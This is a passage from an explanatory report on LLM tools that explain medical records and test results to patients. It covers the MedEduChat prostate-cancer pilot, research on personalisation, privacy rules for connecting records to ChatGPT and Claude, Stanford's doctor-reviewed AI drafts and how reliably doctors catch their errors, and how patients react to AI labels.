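The researchers especially hoped to help patients with limited health literacy, but all 15 men had at least a bachelor's degree, and 14 were White. In the first seven sessions, each man received about 2,600 words, at an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.9. That was probably manageable for men with master's degrees and doctorates but would be a lot for someone who reads with difficulty.

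A study like this is good for finding faults and deciding whether a larger trial is worthwhile. It showed that the agent could hold a conversation based on real records and that men in their seventies and eighties could use it. It also found problems that a designer might not expect, as some men felt isolated with the heavy information and one was frightened by seeing the word "death". Hao and colleagues have registered a plan for a randomised trial, and Mayo Clinic intends to use the agent at all three of its main campuses and for other cancers.

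### Why personalisation scored lowest

Many of the questions, such as what PSA is, had general answers. In the printed chat, MedEduChat gives a standard explanation of PSA and adds the patient's own results at the end. When he asks about treatment, it lists options from monitoring to chemotherapy for advanced disease, without picking out what might apply to him. The agent was also instructed not to give treatment advice, and it declined to answer the most personal question anyone asked, which was about survival.

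The clinicians could judge personalisation only against a summary of each man's record. An answer could score well by mentioning his age, stage or type of treatment, but they couldn't tell whether it addressed what he cared about. They also agreed much less on personalisation (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40) than on correctness (0.84). On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

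A higher score might not have meant better explanations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human raters judged 54.6% of personalised replies no better than generic ones, and even replies from GPT-5.4 were only slightly better on average. One reason is that LLMs tend to use personal details simply because they have them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a reply to a basic economics question that opens by mentioning the user's career as a police officer. In one test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while LLMs did so 6% to 38% of the time. None of this work concerned medical explanations, but a health record contains far more irrelevant detail than a short user profile.

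### What a tailoring agent could know about a patient

An agent might use four kinds of information, which differ in what they should change in the explanation and in how reliable they are.

| Data | Examples | What it should change | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts | Stage, PSA, age, other illnesses | Which options and figures apply | Read the record, then let the patient correct it |
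| Language and literacy | Preferred language, ease with numbers | Wording, length, use of figures and pictures | Ask, then check understanding |
| Preferences and values | Dread of incontinence, wish to be rid of the cancer | Which topics come first and in how much depth | Ask, and ask again later |
| Inferred traits | Anxiety, deference | Pace and tone, if anything | Ask instead of guessing |

Elwyn (2026), in *Claude, I have low-risk prostate cancer*, uses a story to show how these agents would work in practice. Howard, a fit 72-year-old retired accountant, has a biopsy that finds prostate cancer of the lowest-risk type. His urologist offers him surgery, radiotherapy or "keeping an eye on things".

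Clinical facts mostly determine what Howard should hear. Monitoring is a real option because his cancer is low-risk. He is also healthy enough to live a long time, so he needs to know about the next ten or fifteen years, not just the next five. The best figures come from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to one of the three options. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* summarises the results after a median of 15 years.

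| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancer progressed | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Surgery did more harm to sexual function and continence than monitoring, and radiotherapy did more harm to sexual and bowel function, according to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*. An agent should not present these percentages as Howard's own odds, because more than a third of the men in ProtecT had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, and doctors tracked the monitoring group mainly by PSA, without the MRI scans that now help confirm that a cancer is low-risk.

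The record is the right source for most of this, since few patients could give their own biopsy scores from memory. It is fairly reliable except where entries are missing. Howard could easily correct a mistake about whether he has had treatment or what medicines he takes, so the agent should show him the facts it is using.

The patient's language and literacy affect how the agent should present these numbers. Mayo's record includes a learner assessment, a short form that lists the patient's preferred language, whether he needs an interpreter, and how he learns best, such as by reading, listening or watching videos. The form has no field for reading ability or ease with numbers. An agent could guess these from education or occupation, but in Richwine's survey, education did not clearly predict reported understanding.

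Howard's case shows why such guesses can mislead. An agent might correctly infer that he wants figures because he is an accountant, and he is surprised by how few the doctor's leaflet contains. But the leaflet says that five-year survival is the same whichever option he takes, and this upsets him because it seems to mean that his choice doesn't matter. Being good with numbers didn't help him see what that figure leaves out. The agent could confirm that he wants figures by asking him, and could uncover the misunderstanding by asking him to explain the options in his own words.

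There is no consensus on the best way to manage cancer that is still confined to the prostate, according to the review *Prostate Cancer*, so Howard's values should decide between the options. Because he most wants to avoid erection problems and urine leakage, an agent should explain those risks early and in detail. It should still mention that the cancer spread in about 5 more men in 100 with monitoring than with surgery. A man who most wanted to be rid of his cancer should get the same facts in a different order.

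Health records seldom contain values like these, and LLMs are poor at guessing them. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 were 40% to 55% accurate at identifying preferences that users had only hinted at in earlier conversations, and models did worse when a preference went against the stereotype for that kind of person. A model that assumed a 72-year-old man no longer cared much about sex would be wrong about what matters most to Howard. LLMs may do better when they can ask the person questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that they could generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, though success varied a lot between tasks and the users were simulated by GPT-4o.

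A patient's own account of his values is better evidence than any inference, but it can go out of date. Howard forms his view only after reading a leaflet, talking with Claude and attending a second appointment. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how an LLM can wrongly treat an assumption about the user as settled, ask again about something he has already answered, or miss that he has changed his mind and give good advice "for the person the user used to be". A brief check before the decision ("You told me that you most want to avoid leaking urine. Is that still so?") would guard against untested assumptions and missed changes of mind without becoming tiresome.

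An agent would be most likely to infer anxiety. The experts who advised the Mayo team wanted an optimistic, encouraging tone, and the men who found some of the information upsetting might have agreed. If a patient is frightened, an agent can reasonably slow down, explain what a number means before giving it, and offer a call with a nurse. Leaving out the figures on spread to keep him calm would be paternalistic.

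A guess about anxiety could also distort the patient's choice of treatment. Howard's surgeon tells him that waiting makes some men so anxious that they want something done, and an agent that had labelled Howard as anxious might therefore steer him towards surgery. Yet ProtecT found no evidence that anxiety or depression differed between the three groups. Some men surely find monitoring unbearable, but the results give no reason to assume that an anxious man will be calmer after an operation.

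The agent would do better to describe monitoring to Howard and ask whether he could live with it. In ProtecT, monitoring meant a PSA test every three months for a year and every six or twelve months after that, according to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*. Doctors told the men that their cancer might progress unnoticed until the chance of a cure had gone. Howard can say how he feels about that. An LLM with only his typed messages would have to guess, and a short reply could come from fear, tiredness or slow typing. He also could not correct a label he never saw, and it might stay on file long after he had stopped being afraid.

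## Consumer health assistants linked to medical records: the privacy problem

Mayo Clinic runs MedEduChat and keeps the records it reads. In Elwyn's story, Howard instead talks to Claude, Anthropic's assistant for the general public. Since January 2026, some Americans have been able to connect their medical records to assistants like this. Doing so sends a copy of their records from an organisation with strict legal duties to one with looser duties.

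### What patients can connect

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), they could connect lab results, visit summaries and clinical history from US healthcare providers; sleep and activity data from Apple Health; and apps such as MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers. The patient signs in to each provider's portal, and a partner company, b.well, supplies the connection.

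Days later Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, mainly a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and health companies. Alongside it, paying US subscribers could connect their own records to Claude through HealthEx, a startup that, according to Fortune (2026), gathers a patient's records in one place. Anthropic's *HealthEx*, the listing for this connection, names nine functions, such as "get_lab_results" and "get_medications", which work much like MedEduChat's. Anthropic warns there that it does not control outside developers' tools and cannot verify that they won't change.

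Both assistants can explain a result in plain language, compare it with earlier ones and suggest questions for the doctor. ChatGPT can now also send an update unprompted when a new record arrives. Since many clinics release results immediately, a patient could first learn of a cancer from one of these updates.

More connections between assistants and medical records have followed. In September, Pennic (2026) reported a connector for Meta's assistant in *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*. According to Pennic (2026), in *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP*, athenahealth, which supplies record systems to clinics, released one for Claude in November.

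### How OpenAI's promises changed

In January, OpenAI kept Health separate from the rest of ChatGPT. Information could pass from ordinary chats into Health, but not the other way. By July, when OpenAI began offering the feature to all US adults, it had ended this separation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company did so because more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the separate space.

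| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use the records | A separate Health space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Default permission | Automatic within Health | ChatGPT asks first | The user's general plugin setting, normally "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay inside Health | Can carry over to other chats | Can carry over to other chats |
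| Training on the synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations about them | No | No | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |
| Targeting ads | Not with records or conversations | Not with records or conversations | Not with records |

ChatGPT's default permission changed in September. The options, from most to least restrictive, are "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", so the new default probably lets ChatGPT read a newly connected record without asking.

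OpenAI introduced the change to training in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November. Earlier that month, OpenAI still promised on its help page not to train on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings. The current version of that page, *Health in ChatGPT*, limits the promise to the synced data.

Suppose Ruth connects her medical records to ChatGPT. Before prescribing the pill, her doctor ordered a kidney blood test, because the kidneys help clear many such drugs from the body. When she asks about the test, ChatGPT might write, "Your kidney function has fallen from 61 to 52 since March" (invented figures again). OpenAI promises not to train on the lab report, but ChatGPT's answer is part of the conversation, so OpenAI may train on it if her settings allow, even though it repeats what the report says.

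ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a critical blog post. Turning it off does not remove data that OpenAI has already used. Some users reported in September that the setting had come back on without their changing it, though OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Someone who connected their records in July because of the old promise, and has changed nothing since, may now be contributing conversations about their health to training. OpenAI did not specify in the November notice whether the new rule covers older conversations.

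OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. But LLMs sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so if Ruth's chat is used for training, ChatGPT might, but won't necessarily, repeat her kidney results to strangers. OpenAI also says it may review content, so people as well as programs might see what she wrote.

Deleting the data takes several steps. If Ruth disconnects her hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days. Her chats that quote the records remain until she deletes them, and ChatGPT may also have saved memories from those chats.

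Anthropic promised in January that users would have to opt in, could choose what to share, and could disconnect at any time. It also said it does not train models on users' health data. Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* reports that Claude's memory also excludes health conversations.

However, Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* lets the company use such data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. The policy does not define that phrase. If it means, say, counting how many users ask about cholesterol, this use is compatible with the promise on training. Since 2025, Anthropic has allowed itself to train on consumer chats in general if the user agrees. A patient who pastes in a lab report instead of using a connector would need to know which rule applies.

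### One blood test under two sets of rules

The main US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them, as JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health* explains. Ruth's hospital may use her kidney result to treat her, bill for the test and run its own operations without asking her each time, but it needs her written permission to sell the result or use it for most marketing. If the hospital offers an agent like MedEduChat, an outside company that processes the result for the hospital must generally sign a contract accepting many of the same duties.

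Ruth also has a right to send her result to an app. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's, because the law "attaches to the entity holding data, not the data itself", in the words of Paubox, a company that sells HIPAA-compliant email. In an earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI agrees that HIPAA does not apply to the consumer product. Other companies in the chain also disclaim responsibility. NiaHealth, a health company with its own connector, tells customers that its privacy policy stops applying once ChatGPT or Claude receives their data.

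Patients can easily confuse ChatGPT Health with ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals that supports HIPAA compliance. OpenAI announced the hospital product the day after ChatGPT Health, and several people who spoke to The Verge mixed up the two.

Some laws do apply to ChatGPT, so Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, slightly overstated the case when she told The Record that it is bound only by "its own disclosures and promises". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, including by breaking a privacy promise. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach. The rule counts sharing data without the user's permission as a breach, even if nobody hacked the company.

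But a company can change its promises. The FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. A company that announces the change and offers an opt-out is in a stronger legal position, but few patients read such announcements.

Washington and Nevada have laws specifically on consumer health data, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the data it collects may fall under them. According to Apple's *Consumer Health Personal Data Privacy Policy*, Washington's law covers data that may identify a person's past, present or future health, while Nevada's covers data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. Washington's law also expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, and it lets individuals sue. Ruth's rights would therefore depend partly on where she lives.

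HIPAA's protections have limits. Ruth can delete her chats with ChatGPT, but HIPAA gives her no right to make the hospital erase a result. Legal protection also doesn't guarantee security. In 2024 criminals stole data on roughly 190 million people from Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor that has to comply with HIPAA.

### What European law would require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whether a hospital or an app company holds it. It treats health data as a special category, which organisations may process only under listed conditions, such as the person's explicit consent or care by a professional bound by a duty of secrecy. The principle of purpose limitation also requires organisations to collect data for a specified purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Under the principle of data minimisation, they may process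 only the data that purpose requires.

Under these rules, an assistant could use Ruth's kidney result to explain it to her if she explicitly agreed, but the company would need a further justification to train a model on it. Under the GDPR, silence or a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, so leaving on a training setting that is on by default probably would not count either.

Data minimisation conflicts more directly with tailoring, since almost any detail about Ruth might help an explanation fit her. To explain her kidney result, an assistant needs her earlier results and current medicines, but not notes from a psychiatrist she saw thirty years ago. Leaving out those notes might improve the explanation, since LLMs often bring in irrelevant details.

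For now this comparison is hypothetical. OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the January launch, and it still offers Health in ChatGPT only in the US.

### What a tailoring assistant learns about a person

Ruth's record already contains her kidney result, but her conversations with an assistant produce new information about her. Suppose she asks the same question about bleeding four times in a week, often at three in the morning, and once asks whether her son could see the chat. An LLM might infer that she is anxious, that she and her son are on bad terms, or that her memory is failing.

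Any of these guesses could be wrong, but a correct one could harm Ruth more than a wrong one. She may not have told anyone about her memory problem, or even noticed it, so she can hardly have consented to a company knowing about it. Anthropic's policy lists "other information that may be used to infer or derive consumer health data" among the data the company collects. This shows that conversations can contain such information, but it doesn't show that Anthropic builds profiles from them.

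OpenAI says ChatGPT creates memories from conversations, not directly from synced records. This makes little difference to privacy, because a conversation may quote the record and add what Ruth thinks about it. A memory such as "Worries about stroke because her mother died of one" would be useful when ChatGPT next explains her pill, but a supplement seller could also use it to frighten her. It is unknown how large this danger is, because the persuasion experiments did not use medical records.

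Some misuse of health data and chat histories has already happened. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others despite promising not to. The case did not involve an LLM, but it shows that a health company can have a commercial reason to break its privacy promises.

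A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In the clearest case involving a chatbot, a US federal court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Neither order concerned connected medical records, which ChatGPT did not yet support.

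If Ruth had a serious bleed and sued the hospital, its lawyers might ask for her chats to show that she knew about the risk. OpenAI's notice allows disclosure to comply with a legal obligation. According to SuperAge, OpenAI's chief executive has acknowledged that sensitive conversations with AI lack the legal protection of those with doctors or lawyers. The hospital's records could also become evidence, but they would not contain every worry she had typed into the chats.

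Other harms are possible but not documented for these products. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* (2026) includes a warning about advertising and the need to keep health data apart from ChatGPT's other memories. OpenAI has since stopped keeping them apart. The November pages also omit its earlier promise not to use conversations about connected records to target ads, though OpenAI has not said that it uses them this way.

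Insurers might also use people's chats with health assistants, though this risk is more distant. US health insurers generally cannot charge an individual more because of an illness, but life and disability insurers often can, so an applicant's chats about memory loss would be useful to them. OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, so an insurer would have to get the chats another way, such as through a data breach or with the applicant's permission.

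### Why patients might connect their records anyway

When the product launched, Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported that many patients already upload test results to ChatGPT and that more than 40 million people a day consult it about health. If Ruth didn't connect her record, she might paste the lab report into an ordinary chat, along with her name and date of birth. Under OpenAI's July terms, connecting it was arguably the more private choice because it kept the whole conversation out of training, though that advantage shrank in November.

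If Ruth connected her record, the assistant could also check two years of kidney tests and tell her whether a low value is new. ChatGPT asks users to confirm their conditions and medicines and add anything missing, which might prevent errors like MedEduChat's false statement that a man had received no therapy.

Some users value having an assistant linked to their medical records. One early user with several overlapping conditions, quoted in OpenAI's July announcement, said that ChatGPT had turned scattered records into a timeline and made them feel "less lost in my own health history". OpenAI chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence about the typical user. Most of the announcement's other evidence is about the models. For example, GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, which tests models on difficult health tasks but does not measure whether patients understand their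 results better.

A competent adult may reasonably accept some loss of privacy in return for a clearer explanation, and stopping her would be paternalistic. The problem is that the terms can change after she agrees to them. b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* calls clear terms "the starting point of informed consent", but by the end of November, a patient who had read OpenAI's terms carefully in July would have been wrong about the use of her data for training. OpenAI could have asked existing users to opt in to the new use instead of relying on their earlier settings.

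### Protections and their gaps

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off model training | Keeps later chats out of training | Saved chats, memories and anything OpenAI has already used |
| Temporary Chat | Creates no memories | The text still reaches OpenAI |
| A project with its own memory | Keeps health memories out of other chats | Breaches, court orders, and training if the setting is on |
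| "Always ask" | Lets the patient refuse each use of the record | What she types, and answers that quote the record |
| Sharing only some kinds of data | Withholds the rest | What an LLM can infer from the shared part |
| Encryption | Stops outsiders from reading stolen files or intercepted messages | The company can still read the text, and normally has to in order to answer |
| An LLM on the patient's own device | Can answer without sending anything to a company | A stolen or hacked device; smaller LLMs may also explain less well |

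Patients have to find most of these settings themselves, and the people who most need a plain explanation of their results may also struggle with the menus. Apple's *Health App & Privacy* describes a better arrangement for fitness data, in which each app must request access and explain why, and the user can see and change what the app can access. A similar screen for medical records could let Ruth share her kidney tests without her psychiatric notes.

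Legislators could extend HIPAA-like duties to any company that holds medical records. This would give patients a minimum level of protection that a company couldn't remove by updating a web page. But courts could still demand the chats, and rules written for records might not cover guesses about Ruth's fears. A legal privilege for health conversations with AI could keep many chats out of court but wouldn't restrict advertising. A purpose limit like the GDPR's would restrict advertising and training if regulators could find out what companies do with the data.

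Inferred traits need a more specific rule. A company could show Ruth every trait its assistant has inferred about her, let her delete any of them, and use them only to explain her care. The assistant could also keep only her stated preferences and discard its guesses after each conversation. She would then sometimes have to repeat herself, and anyone who obtained her saved chats could still make the same guesses.

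## Stanford's test-result drafts: doctor review and telling patients

Ruth's own clinic could also have an LLM draft an explanation of her kidney test, which her doctor would check before sending. Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, built a tool that works this way. US health privacy law would cover her data, which it wouldn't if she gave the result to ChatGPT. But her safety would depend on the doctor noticing the LLM's mistakes, and she might think her doctor wrote the whole explanation.

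### Drafts for the doctor to edit

Stanford's tool uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, to draft a plain-language comment in the health record when a patient's blood test, scan or biopsy comes back. According to Stanford's announcement, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025), doctors can edit or ignore the draft, and it doesn't reach the patient until a doctor approves it. Ten primary care doctors tried the tool for a month. Stanford revised it based on their feedback, then gave it to 24 doctors for two more months. The announcement describes the feedback from these pilots as positive but anecdotal.

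Stanford then invited more primary care clinicians to use the tool between January and March 2025. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed them after four or eight weeks. Of the 244 who had used it at least once, 93 replied.

| Clinicians' view of the tool | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Easy to use | 84.9% |
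| Useful for laboratory results | 72.0% |
| Useful for imaging results | 63.4% |
| Gives higher-quality explanations | 72.0% |
| Makes them more efficient | 71.0% |
| Ready for broad use | 53.8% |
| Motivates them to send comments more often | 41.9% |

Clinicians who had given up on the tool had less reason to reply, so these figures are probably too favourable. If none of the 151 who did not reply found it useful for laboratory results, the true share would be 27%. The survey did not include patients, and some of the researchers had worked on the tool.

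The last row of the table may matter most to patients, because without an AI draft some of them would get no explanation. One clinician wrote that the drafts covered all the results, "which I often used to skip".

The clinicians complained mainly about accuracy. Of their 16 written comments about it, 13 were negative, including a complaint that some lab results were "not addressed or incorrectly addressed". Another clinician objected to the stock phrase "this is common for your age". Several wanted shorter drafts, and some suggested giving the LLM more context from recent visit notes.

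Ruth's case shows why those notes matter. Suppose her draft reads: "Your kidney function is a little lower than in March. This is common for your age." Both sentences could be true, but they don't mention the new pill, which is why her doctor ordered the test. An LLM given only her results could compare them with earlier ones, but the results wouldn't include the doctor's reason for testing her.

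Epic, which supplies Stanford's record system, now offers a similar function in an assistant called Art. Memorial Hermann, a Texas hospital group, began piloting it in December 2025 and has used it to write more than 55,000 messages. Epic reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results when clinicians started from Art's draft. Patients may have understood more, or clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for simple results. One Stanford clinician, however, used the drafts less because patients replied with more questions.

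Epic also reports an average saving of nine seconds per comment. The median estimate from Stanford's clinicians was a saving of 1.1 minutes, but estimates ranged from five minutes saved to more than three minutes lost. At nine seconds each, a hospital group would save about 138 hours over 55,000 messages.

### Do doctors catch the mistakes?

Shah and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts or measure how many the clinicians corrected. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested this directly in a simulation. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked them to review and edit each one. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four drafts contained significant errors:

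- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unchanged. So for each faulty draft, at least four doctors edited the text but left the error in. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Clinics therefore can't assume that a doctor has checked a draft just because they edited it.

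Afterwards, 19 of the doctors called the drafts helpful and 15 believed they were safe to use. The Stanford survey included similar questions, and this result suggests that favourable answers are a poor guide to how many errors get past doctors' review.

The simulation was small and used fictitious patients. In practice, a doctor might be more alert after knowing the child for years, or less alert with sixty messages to answer. The researchers suggested that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors may become less likely to notice the remaining errors as models improve and make fewer of them.

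*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a similar effect among radiologists. In a study of mammogram reading, incorrect AI suggestions made them more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were.

Review worked better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, in which six doctors used an LLM's drafts to write discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one hallucination, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. This was only one error, and of a kind that is easy to catch, because a doctor can check the record and see that it mentions no splint.

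Omissions are harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of dictated and AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that the doctor has to think of what should be in the text. Two of the four errors in the simulation were largely omissions, because the drafts didn't mention a possible emergency. Ruth's draft also has an omission. Her doctor will find nothing wrong by checking each sentence against the lab report, and can catch the omission only by remembering the pill.

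The audit of discharge notes also found six harmless omissions, and doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item more than half the time. A checking system that flagged every omission would soon become a nuisance.

A second LLM could help by checking the first. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, using drafts from another Stanford tool, which writes replies to patients' messages. The checker read the patient's message, the draft and up to five similar past messages with the replies clinicians sent. A doctor then labelled the errors in 100 drafts for comparison.

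The doctor found at least one error in 57 of the drafts. The rate among all drafts is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included many that an automated checker had already flagged. With the past replies, the checker found 59 of the 102 errors the doctor labelled and raised 75 false alarms. Without them, it found only 30 and raised 102 false alarms. Even with the replies, it missed about four errors in ten, and doctors who see many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings.

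A much simpler program could compare the draft with the lab report and list any abnormal result missing from the draft. This would address one of the Stanford clinicians' complaints, but it would not help Ruth, whose draft includes the result but not what it means for her treatment. The tool could help in her case by showing the draft alongside the doctor's reason for ordering the test.

### How much of a draft would a doctor keep?

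Hospitals adopt these tools to save time, but doctors need time to review the drafts carefully. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing their own replies. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but the researchers have not yet timed doctors doing either task.

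The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and 700 messages for testing. An LLM compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated what the clinician would have to delete and add. No doctor sent the drafts to patients.

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of those five are already in the draft. The clinician could keep 2/10 of the draft (its precision, 0.2), and the draft supplies 2/5 of what she wanted to write (its recall, 0.4). The score combines the two:

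score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.27

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed similarly. On 100 partly synthetic messages, its precision was 0.20, its recall 0.43 and its average score 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret that score as 26% less editing.

One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as a draft for another clinician. Clinicians differ so much in what they write that a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as Gemini's. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the draft is bad, only that this clinician would have written something else.

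More importantly for safety, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while 2% of drafts from three small models with no special training or guidance included such questions. The same models' drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

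Telling the models what kinds of content a good reply contains raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%. Better instructions can therefore partly fix the problem, and larger or newer models may omit these questions less often. Until the problem is fixed, a doctor who starts from a draft with a confident explanation may not think to ask the symptom questions it left out.

Clinicians reject most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.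 Hospitals that want doctors to review drafts properly may have to accept that the tool improves explanations without saving much time.

### How patients react to an AI label

Patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina preferred AI-written replies to doctors' replies, but liked them less when they were labeled as AI-written. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in late 2023 with 1,455 members of Duke's patient advisory committee and reported it in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*.

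Each participant received three imaginary exchanges over three weeks: a request for a prescription refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Either GPT-3.5 or a doctor had written each reply. The researchers varied the label separately, to distinguish its effect from that of the text. The label named AI, named a human or was missing, so some labels were false. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

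| Comparison | Satisfied with the exchange | Difference in average rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI, against written by a doctor | 85.0% and 75.6% | +0.30 | +0.23 to +0.37 |
| Labelled as AI, against labelled as human | 78.0% and 82.0% | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.05 |
| Labelled as AI, against no label | 78.0% and 81.0% | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |

The text affected scores more than the label did. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether a doctor or AI wrote the reply, so the two effects can roughly be added. An honestly labelled AI reply would then score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled doctor's reply. The label's effect did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the topic.

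GPT-3.5's replies were longer and more detailed, and participants rated the AI replies 0.43 points higher for making them feel cared for. But doctors had checked the AI replies for accuracy beforehand, and participants could be satisfied with a message without understanding it. The participants were also older and better educated than most patients, and few patients in 2023 had experience with AI replies.

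Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, varied only who readers believed had written the advice. In two experiments with 2,280 people in total, everyone read the same four exchanges, on stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group believed a doctor had written the advice, another believed an AI had, and a third believed both had. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all of it and a doctor had edited it.

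In the first experiment, people who thought the advice came from a doctor rated it 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than people who thought it came from AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time. The gap in perceived empathy was similar. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

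In the second experiment, whose sample was chosen to represent the UK population, people were also less willing to follow advice when they believed AI had been involved. The gap was at least 0.31 standard deviations.

The most important finding for Stanford is that advice labelled as coming from a doctor and AI together scored no better on reliability or empathy than advice labelled as coming from AI, even though the joint label was the accurate one. Patients may not give a clinic much credit for having a doctor review its drafts.

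The loss of trust can extend to the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they had read that the doctor used AI, even for administrative work. For administrative use, the trustworthiness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.66 points.

### Should the clinic tell Ruth?

In the Duke experiment, unlabelled messages scored about the same as messages labelled as human-written, so Cavalier and colleagues suspect that patients assume a person wrote the unlabelled ones. A clinic that doesn't tell patients about the LLM benefits from this assumption, which it knows may be false, but telling them may make some less willing to follow good advice.

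Patients have told Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, that he always writes a comment on their results and that it makes them feel much better, according to Armitage. Some of that comfort surely comes from the explanation, but some may come from believing that their doctor considered their case. That belief is still mostly true if he reads the result and agrees with every sentence of the draft, but it is false if he only glances at the draft before clicking "send".

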